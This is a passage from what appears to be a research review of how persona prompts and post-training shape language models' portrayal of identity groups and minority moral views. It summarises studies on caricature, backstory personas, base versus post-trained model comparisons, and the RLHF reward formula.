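Other work suggests how stereotypes enter a persona's answers. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) found that models with a persona were more consistent on traits that fit the persona's stereotype. When the prompt left a trait open and no stereotype applied, they often fell back on a default character. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 recent models on a related task, describing users from limited information. The models made unsupported inferences 44.8% of the time for users who fit a stereotype and 37.0% for users who defied one, and the rate was higher for the first group in every model. Neither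 result concerns moral opinions directly, but both indicate that models tend to fill in what they aren't told about a person with whatever usually goes with the label, and a short persona leaves out most of what a person thinks.

### The group as outsiders describe it

A persona prompt can produce a stereotype even if the training text includes writing by the group itself. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, point out that online text rarely comes with its author's demographic identity. A blind woman writing about immigration usually has no reason to mention that she is blind, and when the words "blind person" do appear, the writer may well be sighted. A prompt containing those words can therefore lead the model to draw more on text about blind people than on text by them.

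Researchers tested whether language models prompted to take a group's perspective answer more like its members or like outsiders imitating them. The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered from the perspective of the same group. The researchers removed explicit identity words and compared the answers using six measures.

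When asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision (six measures for each of four models), 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. White Americans seldom comment on being white, which may explain why the models' version of them resembles other people's. On political questions, the same pattern appeared in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for white people. In tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic, the persona made little difference.

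In one answer, GPT-4, asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, explained that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. The human participants with impaired vision included people who were colour-blind, and even a blind person may have an opinion on immigration that has nothing to do with sight.

The models may also resemble the outsiders because both were told to speak as someone else. People imitating a group have to signal which group they mean, while members answering for themselves do not. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the act of imitation, and removing the identity words would not eliminate all of it. This offers little reassurance to people who use persona prompts, since they are asking the model to imitate.

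Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity and measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions in 100 answers to a question. For example, when describing being non-binary, the models often wrote about how hard it is when other people ignore one's pronouns, while one participant described using both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated.

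They attribute this flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for giving likely text a high probability. That can't be the whole explanation, because the objective alone doesn't favour dropping a minority view. If 20% of the relevant text expresses that view, the model that best meets the objective gives it a 20% probability. Post-training is another possible cause. One of the four flattened models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on data without moralising answers, which is evidence against safety training in particular as the cause. But it was still a post-trained assistant, and the study included no base model.

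Two simple remedies helped a little. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, presumably because people's writing appears with their names more often than with racial labels. This worked less well for white men and women, and a name can't show that someone belongs to most moral minorities. Raising the temperature made GPT-4's wording more varied, but at 1.4 it wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less than people's on the measures of meaning.

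### Measuring caricature

A persona's answer may differ from the default for good reason, so difference alone does not make it a stereotype. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a set of answers that can be distinguished from those of an unspecified "person" (individuation) and that exaggerate what is characteristic of the persona at the expense of the topic.

To measure individuation, they train a classifier to separate the two sets of answers. For exaggeration, they generate two reference texts, one from an unspecified person on the topic and one from the persona with no topic at all. They find the words that distinguish these texts and use them to construct a scale running from the topic to the persona. The score is

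exaggeration = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀),

where s is the position on that scale of the persona's answers about the topic, s₀ is the position of the unspecified person's answers, and s₁ is the position of the persona's topic-free text. Suppose these are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. The exaggeration is then 0.5, meaning that the answer is halfway between a discussion of the topic and a generic self-description.

They applied this to GPT-4 with 15 personas. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and low for men and women. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, the non-binary persona's posts focused on identity. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, and uncontroversial topics produced more than controversial ones. A researcher who wants a group's moral opinion should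 therefore probably ask about a particular case, such as whether a named hospital policy is acceptable, rather than about "health".

The measure only compares GPT-4's outputs with each other, so it can't show how often real non-binary people bring up their identity. It also misses stereotypes that appear when the prompt gives no topic but don't carry over to text on specific topics. For example, the "woman" persona scored low, even though GPT-4 wrote about a new vacuum cleaner when given that persona and no topic.

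Personas that dissent from their group seem to be less caricatured by this standard. Liu and colleagues used an adapted version of the score and found less exaggeration for incongruous personas (0.114) than for congruous ones (0.146). A stance that clashes with the group gives the model something to write about other than the group. So prompts for incongruous personas, which are the most likely to fail outright, may also give less stereotyped answers when they succeed.

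### Life stories in place of labels

If the label brings in the stereotype, one alternative is to describe a person through a life story. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, generated about 10,000 first-person life stories by having base models answer "Tell me about yourself". One narrator was in their sixties and remembered going to school hungry and their mother spending grocery money on roses. The researchers then asked each story's narrator demographic questions, used the answers to match stories to the people in a Pew survey, and had the model continue each story by answering the survey.

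The order of these steps matters for dissent. In a standard persona prompt the group comes first and the model infers the person. Here the model writes a person before anyone has mentioned a group, so there is more room for a conservative with unusual opinions. (The researchers did add demographic details to the matched stories before the survey, which may bring some of the stereotype back.)

The backstories improved survey fit only slightly. With Llama 3 70B, the average Wasserstein distance from real opinion on the first of three surveys was 0.227, compared with 0.238 for the better of two ordinary demographic prompts. Two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.057. On that survey, the backstories therefore closed about 6% of the gap between the better demographic prompt and this human benchmark. Across the three surveys, they closed between 4% and 14%. With Mixtral 8x22B, the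 same kind of backstory did worse than a short biography on two of the three surveys. The paper's larger figures, 18% and 27%, come from comparing well-matched backstories with randomly matched ones.

Kang and colleagues extended the method with simulated interviews. A base model answered up to ten open questions about its character's life, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained irrelevant text. This produced about 40,000 backstories, many of them several thousand words long. They tested the personas on what partisans think of each other, a topic on which members and outsiders often have different beliefs. One test used a hostility gap, the difference between how a party's members and its opponents rate that party on traits such as morality and intelligence. The table averages this gap over the two parties.

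| Base model | Best demographic prompt | Anthology backstory | Interview backstory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.29 |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The human gap was 1.62. Interviews closed between a fifth and two-thirds of the distance from the best demographic prompt to that figure, much better than the earlier backstories did on ordinary opinion questions. In three of the five models, though, the shorter Anthology stories did about as well as the interviews. The demographic prompts here made partisans too mild, so not every shallow persona is exaggerated.

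GPT-4o failed differently, placing the parties about the right distance apart but giving nearly everyone in each party the same view. Kang and colleagues prompted it with backstories and expert-style summaries of each character. Its average gap of 1.38 was closer to the human one than any base model's, but its answers had only about half the human spread and were rarely extreme. GPT-4o differed from the other models in both training and prompt, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference in results.

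Results on the other two tests were uneven. People tend to overestimate how hostile the other party is to them, but with demographic prompts Llama 3.1's personas underestimated it. With interview backstories, they overestimated it, as people do. But Qwen2's Republican personas still exaggerated the other side's views more than twice as much as real Republicans do. The consistency of the backstories seemed to matter a good deal. In one experiment, filtering out contradictory backstories reduced the distance from human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

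These results support using backstories to get more realistic variation, at least from base models. They don't yet show that backstories represent dissenters better, because neither study checked whether people with unusual opinions for their group got personas with those opinions. Vivid detail isn't good evidence of accuracy either. *More Is Not More* (2026) gives examples in which fuller persona descriptions led to personal anecdotes instead of abstract remarks about gender roles, which made the answers sound more like individuals whether or not any real person would agree with them.

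A more radical option is to drop demographic groups. Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, grouped 18,339 Pew respondents by their answers into six clusters, each of which mixed demographic groups. They trained a small component to turn a position in this space of opinions into an input for the model, and reported improvements of 57% to 77% over their best baselines. Clustering by answers removes the demographic label that causes trouble for incongruous personas. But a cluster averages about 3,000 people, so rare views can be lost in it, as they are in a group like "conservatives". The method can also represent a single respondent, which avoids that problem but requires many of that person's answers.

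### Judgments by members of the group

People outside a group are poor judges of whether a persona of that group is accurate. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe stereotypes about groups they have less experience with, so a caricature may seem realistic to them.

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) shows that personas can be useful even when nobody has checked them with the people they represent. Fulay and Roy built a tool that used the discussion at a student assembly on campus sustainability to generate personas of absent people, such as local business owners and maintenance staff. The 19 students found that it raised points they had missed, and some groups adopted questions about the cost to small businesses. They also found some of its output too general, and one warned that it could become "a poor substitute for actually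 bringing in diverse voices". No business owners or maintenance staff assessed the personas' output.

*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared models with real people in Bangladesh. Human answers received better ratings than the models' answers for every category of persona, and all the models did much worse than people on culturally specific questions. This is useful evidence from outside the United States, but ratings of how convincing a persona seems do not show whether it expresses the group's moral views accurately.

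*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a government can't meet a duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, even if the model is accurate, because consultation also gives people a say in the decision. To assess accuracy, the paper recommends comparing the model's answers with people's reasons, their confidence and the variation within the group, as well as their average choices.

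The study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to letting a group judge its own portrayal. Members supplied the answers used for comparison, but software did the comparing. A more direct test would show people who hold a minority position several unattributed statements of it, some written by a model and some by others who share the view, and ask which ones they would endorse. If the position is a dissenting one within a group, the judges would have to be dissenters themselves. Most cattle ranchers could confirm that a model's typical rancher sounds right, but they might be no better than anyone else at judging its portrayal of a rancher who has come to think that slaughter is wrong.

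## Do pretrained models voice views that their post-trained versions do not?

Most of the personas described so far came from post-trained models. Post-training may have made their answers narrow or stereotyped, or the base models may already have had the same faults. Researchers can separate these possibilities by giving both versions of a model the same task, but only if the developer has released both. The companies with the most capable models don't release their base versions, so the evidence comes from open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, with up to 72 billion parameters.

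In these comparisons, base models usually come closer to people when researchers look at the model's own answers, while large post-trained models often come closer when asked to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from this difference in method. None of the studies counted how often a particular rare moral view appeared before and after post-training. They measured the whole spread of answers, or how well a model predicted individual people, so their results are only indirect evidence about rare views.

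### Predicting people from their earlier answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) assembles more than 90 tasks, many of which have no single right answer. In a typical task, the prompt contains a short description and several answers that one person gave to earlier questions, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. This tests in-context steerability, or whether examples in the prompt can override what the model would otherwise predict. The paper compares base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each post-trained model, it uses the best result from three prompt formats, which if anything favours post-training.

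In 76 comparisons on tasks with a fixed set of answers, the post-trained version was significantly less accurate than the pretrained one in 35 and more accurate in 7. Nearly all the rest showed no significant difference. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training optimises for. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, with examples in the prompt, the post-trained models were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2, so they had not become worse at using examples in general. The loss of steerability was specific to tasks that required adapting to a new person or source.

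The models' probabilities changed more than their accuracy. One task was to predict the answers of individual World Values Survey respondents, with up to 21 earlier answers as examples. The table shows how often each model's top choice was right and the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's real answers (calculated from the published losses).

| Model | Top choice right: base | Top choice right: post-trained | Probability of real answer: base | Probability of real answer: post-trained |
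|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 22% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 21% | 17% |

Gemma's top choice was right almost as often after post-training. The typical probability it gave to a respondent's actual answer fell so far because, when the respondent chose something else, the post-trained model had often given that answer almost no probability. Predictions worsened most for people who gave unexpected answers. Llama changed much less, so the size of the drop depends on how a developer does the post-training.

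The same pattern appeared when the prompt described only a population. On GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues' collection of international survey questions, Sorensen and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' token probabilities and the human answers. Post-training raised it from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama. Across seven datasets and three models, post-training increased the divergence in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the one exception involved random draws from an urn, not human opinions. The comparison favors the base models in one respect, because they typically put only about half of their probability on valid answers, and the researchers rescaled that half before comparing it with the survey.

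*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a much larger dataset of human behaviour, Psych-201, which contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The researchers gave each model the instructions and everything a participant had seen and done so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to the participant's next response. Base models predicted participants' responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families.

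The average difference was small. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. But the difference grew over successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 for Qwen2 and 0.04 for Qwen2.5 to 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The trend comes from only one developer's models, but it is evidence against the idea that the problem is limited to older training methods.

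Binz and colleagues found that post-training also lowered accuracy, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. If post-training only concentrated probability on the answer a model already favoured, its top choice, and therefore its accuracy, would stay the same.

They also tested personas by preceding each transcript with an interview in which the participant stated facts such as age, gender, nationality and education. This changed the predictions by between -0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, for base and post-trained models alike, so the personas gave almost no help in predicting individuals. The test was hard for personas because the transcript already shows how the person has behaved, which is often more informative than their age. Many of the tasks also have little to do with demographics, such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. Of the more than 100 datasets that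 Psych-201 added to its predecessor, only two concern moral judgment. Still, personas gave no more help in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. A persona might improve predictions of a group's average without much improving predictions of any one member.

### Giving an opinion and estimating opinions

Both of these studies relied on token probabilities, which tend to make post-trained models look worse. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of measurement could explain why other studies disagree. They distinguish emulation, in which a model answers many times as individual people and the answers form a distribution, from estimation, in which it gives the percentages directly.

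They used 59 Pew questions about economic matters and real answers from the US public and six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people who call themselves very conservative. For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, without seeing the options, and a second language model matched each answer to an option. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had already named their group. The post-trained models were instructed to answer as a member of the group. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, where lower is better. An equal split across the options would score 0.271.

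| Model | Generated answers: base | Generated answers: post-trained | Stated percentages: base | Stated percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the generated answers much less accurate in all three pairs and the stated percentages somewhat more accurate in two, so conclusions about its effect could depend on which measure is used. The post-trained models also gave more repetitive answers. Their answers to a question were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers were, measured by shared two-word sequences, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

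The base models did better, but they beat an equal split in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation. They beat it in 20 by Wasserstein distance, which suggests that they put answers near the right part of the scale but got the exact shares wrong. Between 13% and 21% of their answers were too garbled or irrelevant to match to any option. The matching agreed with a human annotator in only 74% of the cases checked.

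Base models had a clearer advantage in representing how groups differ. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, in the models' answers and in the survey. Compared with the survey, the differences between groups were about 70% as large in the base models' answers and about twice as large in the post-trained models' answers. The post-trained result fits the evidence that assistants exaggerate group identities. The base models were also better at reproducing which groups are far apart and which are close (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, against 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models).

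After post-training, the models represented very conservative Americans worst. Qwen3's generated answers were at a distance of 0.597 from this group's real answers, compared with 0.284 for its base version. Even the stated percentages moved further from the real answers in all three pairs. The change was slight for the two larger models, which improved by Wasserstein distance, but Olmo 3 7B's distance rose from 0.268 to 0.370. For very liberal Americans, post-training clearly improved the two larger models' stated percentages. Post-training may therefore improve estimates least for the groups that assistants already represent badly.

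### Why a large benchmark favours post-trained models

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They combined 20 datasets, ranging from moral dilemmas to economic games, and tested how well 45 models could predict the distribution of people's answers. The benchmark's score is based on

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance / equal split's distance),

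where both distances are total variation distances from the human answers. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than an equal split scores 0. (To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers average the equal split's distance over each dataset.)

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Post-training raised the score in seven of the eight matched pairs with more than 10 billion parameters, for instance from 13.3 to 27.6 for Qwen2.5 72B. It lowered the score in all five smaller pairs, for instance from 8.8 to -12.0 for Qwen2.5 3B.

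However, Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. They read token probabilities from base models and asked post-trained models to state percentages. To check this choice, they also read token probabilities from several post-trained models. Every one did much worse than with stated percentages, and many scored far below zero. The choice makes sense if the goal is the best available forecast of a survey, but it compares the answers a base model would give with a post-trained model's report about other people. A higher score is therefore no evidence that post-trained models voice more views. The table shows how much the results depend on the method of measurement.

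| Study | Base model measured by | Post-trained model measured by | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues | Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Base |
| Binz and colleagues | Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Base |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues, emulation | Generated answers | Generated answers | Base |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues, estimation | Stated percentages | Stated percentages | Post-trained, in two of three pairs |
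| Hu and colleagues | Token probabilities | Stated percentages | Post-trained, in most large models |

Differences in prompting explain some of the remaining disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues gave models 22 tasks that each have many valid answers, and counted the different valid answers in 100 attempts. With only a description of the task, base models averaged 5.8 and post-trained models 11.7. With three examples added, base models averaged 44.2 and post-trained models 20.7. This need for examples may explain why He and colleagues found that base models hardly responded to instructions to write as a liberal or a conservative. A researcher who gives a base model only an instruction can easily underestimate how varied its answers can be.

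### Large disagreements and small minorities

For minority views, the way the benchmark's scores change with disagreement matters more than the overall ranking. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide equally among all the options. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with near-consensus. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8, post-training lowered scores. On a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76% to 24%.

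The entropy result is informative about large disagreements, but it is almost no evidence of how well post-trained models represent rare views, because total variation barely penalises a model for leaving out a small minority. If 5% of people dissent on a two-option question, the entropy is only 0.29, well inside the range where post-trained models are ahead, yet a model that gave the majority answer every time would still score 89 out of 100.

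The base models' advantage on divided questions is also partly ambiguous, because a model that has no information about a question and spreads its probability evenly across the answers will look more accurate the more evenly people divide. Most base models in the benchmark scored below 15, so on average they were not much more accurate than an equal split. Some of the reversal could therefore come from an uninformed even spread that happens to match human disagreement. The correlations between groups that Grief-Albert and colleagues reported are better evidence that base models represent real disagreement, because a model that gave every group the same even spread could not produce them.

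Hu and colleagues tried to separate the good and bad effects of post-training statistically. They estimated that post-training lost 1.7 points by making predictions less spread out and gained 6.5 points in other ways. They attribute the gain mainly to better instruction-following. But the post-trained models were also the ones that stated percentages, so the analysis can't show how much of the gain came from the training and how much came from the different measurement.

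The benchmark also shows which groups assistants struggle with. For five of the best post-trained models, the researchers compared scores on the same questions with and without a demographic group in the prompt. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at 9.91 points, compared with 4.97 for political affiliation or ideology, 4.83 for religious affiliation, 1.50 for age and 1.24 for gender. These drops are probably larger than they would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers used questions on which groups differ most. But a persona matters most on such questions, and many minority moral positions have a religious basis.

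The same five models did very badly, often worse than predicting an equal split, on questionnaires about belief in conspiracy theories and about Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for personal gain. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training inhibits models from simulating views that conflict with its goals. This is plausible, but the breakdown by dataset covers only post-trained models, so it doesn't show whether their base versions would have done better. The models were just as poor at predicting how funny people would find a set of jokes, which is mostly a matter of taste. GPT-4.1 also scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, where we would expect a low score if this explanation were right.

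### Is the lost variety worth keeping?

Variety has no value if it consists of bad answers. Suppose a base model answers a question five times. One answer is off topic, another is a fragment of code, and the other three each make one good point. A post-trained version that makes all three points every time is less varied but has lost nothing useful.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the diversity lost in post-training reflects a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. A model shows distributional pluralism when its different answers express different views, and Overton pluralism when a single answer presents the range of reasonable views.

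One study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, sampling five answers to each. On the controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. But the average length also rose from 37 words to 412, and GPT-4's helpfulness rating rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5. The base model mostly answered yes or no, whereas the chat model usually presented both sides. When a base answer contained material that the chat answer lacked, GPT-4 tended to rate the base answer as unhelpful.

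This is a good reason not to treat similar wording as proof of lost content, but it doesn't explain the survey results. Someone answering a survey question picks one option, so a model simulating that person can't combine several views in one answer. If every simulated Republican picks the same option, the Republicans who disagree are missing from the results, even if the same model would include their views in an essay.

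The study also provides little evidence that post-training preserves minority moral views. Many of its questions are more factual than moral, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. Five samples are also too few to detect a rare view reliably, since an answer with a probability of 4% has only an 18% chance of appearing in five draws. The researchers used a temperature of 0.5, which makes rare answers even rarer. If the model is choosing between just two tokens, a 4% option falls to about 0.2%, and its chance of appearing in five draws falls below 1%. The base model's samples would therefore seldom have contained such a view, so the study would probably have missed its removal by post-training.

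The helpfulness ratings are another difficulty, because an answer that flatly says killing animals for food is gravely wrong might be rated low for being one-sided. Losing that answer would then count as an improvement in quality, even though it is the kind of answer at issue. The researchers also sorted answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", which leaves no separate category for positions that reject the terms of the question.

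Lake and colleagues found no sign that post-training systematically suppressed particular viewpoints in their data, but they did not study subjective questions connected with identity. They also warn against taking the results as evidence that models handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings.

Mentioning a view also differs from voicing it. A balanced answer may report that some people consider killing animals gravely wrong, which is useful to a reader who wants an overview, but it may not argue for that view as someone who holds it would. Mill thought people needed to hear the argument made that way. The study did not test whether the chat model could argue one side when asked.

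A second experiment by Lake and colleagues is sometimes relevant to claims that post-training changes little. They prompted base models with sample answers from the chat model and a summary of the answer they wanted. On the open-ended questions, the best of five base-model answers then resembled a chat answer almost as closely as chat answers resembled each other (0.33 against 0.34). This indicates that the base model could already produce answers much like the chat model's. It doesn't show that the chat model can still produce everything the base model could, and the survival of minority views depends on that.

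### Comparisons that leave out the base model

Some of the best-known results compare one kind of post-training with another. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) studied whether simulated people differ consistently from one another. They had models simulate 150 people and asked each simulated person twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. If everyone in a population draws answers from the same distribution, one person's two answers will differ about as much as answers from two different people. Real people are more consistent with themselves than with others. This matters for dissent because a model can produce scattered unusual answers without simulating anyone who consistently holds an unusual view.

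No model came close to the human score of 15.8 on this measure of stable differences. Models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower than models without it, a statistically clear but small difference on that scale. In a second task, people and models judged which of two animals, or which of two politicians, was more similar to a third. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the models' probability by about 0.08, and most models showed no more variety for politicians than for animals. Persona descriptions added less variety than unrelated or scrambled sentences in the prompt.

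Nearly all the models without preference training had already gone through other fine-tuning, usually on example answers. Llama 2, the only base model in the study, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of the results for both tasks. Their findings suggest that preference training narrows a model's answers further, but can't show how much the earlier fine-tuning had already narrowed them.

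Liu, Diab and Fried reported a result that seems to contradict this. They found that Llama 2 models with preference training were easier to steer towards a stated opinion than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. But they also did not test the base model, which helps to explain the result. If supervised fine-tuning does a lot of damage and preference training repairs part of it, the preference-trained model will look like an improvement even if it is still worse than the base model. Hu and colleagues scored the OLMo 2 family at each stage of training, and their results show that this can happen.

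| Size | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | -11.4 | -19.6 | -21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | -20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

At 13 billion parameters, DPO raised the score by 30 points compared with supervised fine-tuning, but the result was still below the base model's. A study without the base model would have reported only the gain. This pattern did not hold at the other sizes. DPO took the largest model above its base version and made the smallest one worse. The change in measurement could also explain some of the fall after supervised fine-tuning, since the model may be bad at writing out percentages.

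The two kinds of steering also require different abilities. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the prompt stated the opinion and the model had to write in support of it, which mainly tests instruction following. In the experiments by Sorensen and colleagues, the model had to infer a person's outlook from a few answers and keep other possibilities open. Preference training could plausibly improve the first ability while weakening the second. Adding a base model to the first experiment with the same bare instruction would not settle the matter either, because the unsuitable prompt could produce a low score even if the model represented the opinion well.

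## How does post-training weaken access to views it does not favour?

Comparisons of released models suggest that post-training makes a model worse at adapting to an unfamiliar person. These comparisons can't show why, because developers change many things at once. To study the cause, researchers have run post-training themselves and tested the model at many points during the process. The mathematics of reward training explains much of what they found about default behaviour, but much less about how the model responds when they prompt it for a particular view.

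### How a small reward gap becomes a rare answer

In RLHF, developers want high-reward answers from a model that stays close to where it started. For each prompt, the ideal result is the set of answer probabilities that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new ‖ old).

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. The result is zero if nothing has changed. As before, a larger β means a weaker penalty. (Many papers instead use β for the weight of the penalty, which reverses its meaning.)

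The solution is the formula given earlier, written out in full:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z,

where Z is the sum of old probability × exp(β × reward) over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward and substitute the result into the objective. For any candidate set of probabilities, the objective becomes

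(1/β) × [log Z − KL(candidate ‖ formula)].

Z is the same for every candidate, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the candidate equals the formula.

Dividing one answer's probability by another's cancels Z and leaves the old odds multiplied by exp(β × reward gap). Suppose that before training, a model expresses some view in 30% of its answers to a neutral question, and the reward for that view is 1 point lower than for the alternative. The third column of the table shows how often the model expresses the view after training.

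| β | Odds multiplied by | View that starts at 30% | View that starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 13.6% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 2.1% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.3% | 11% |

The pressure depends only on the product of β and the reward gap, so the same β can produce very different pressure in two studies that score answers on different scales.

A small majority among the people who compare answers can create a damaging reward gap. Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the gap between the two rewards, so a 60–40 split corresponds to a gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41. If the model starts out giving the two answers equally often, the one that 40% of people prefer falls to 12% at β = 5 and to 1.7% at β = 10.

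### From neutral questions to requests

The formula applies to each prompt separately. The view that killing animals for food is wrong has different starting probabilities, and possibly different rewards, under the prompts "Is it wrong to kill animals for food?" and "Argue that it is wrong to kill animals for food". If the reward model favours answers that do what the prompt asks, training can make the view rarer in answers to the first prompt and more common in answers to the second. Default behaviour can therefore concentrate on one perspective (default collapse) without the model getting worse at taking up a perspective on request (steerability loss).

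Steerability can still fall if the reward model gives a view a lower score even when the prompt asks for it. The last column of the table shows this case for a view that the model initially gives 95% of the time on request. At β = 3, the model still gives the view about half the time on request, but almost never in answer to the neutral question.

Access can also weaken because a real model uses the same weights to answer every prompt. The formula leaves this out, since its derivation assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. Training on neutral questions can therefore change the model's answers to requests that never appeared in training. How far the change spreads has to be determined by experiment.

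### Supervised fine-tuning sets most stances early

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of post-training, trains the model on example answers to prompts. The training loss on a prompt is lowest when the model gives the example answer a probability of 1. SFT has no reward model and usually no penalty for moving away from the original model.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how models' stances change during this stage and the preference training that follows. They used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. At regular intervals during training, they sampled five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

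Bhatia and colleagues compared two popular SFT datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, while a language model generated most of Alpaca from a small set of human examples. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was already close to its peak after 9% of the training. On Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. These shifts match the data. Of the examples sampled on the relevant topics, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. Both datasets are mainly used to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in opinions was a side effect.

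Preference training on two standard datasets changed stances much less. The researchers tried PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF), DPO, and SimPO, a DPO variant that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. They call the changes minimal. This is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points, but less so for climate change, where PPO raised support by 20 points and SimPO by 27.

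The reward formula helps explain why most of the changes were small. In these datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style, so the reward gap between stances is small. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO left it unchanged, although weakening its KL penalty allowed larger shifts.

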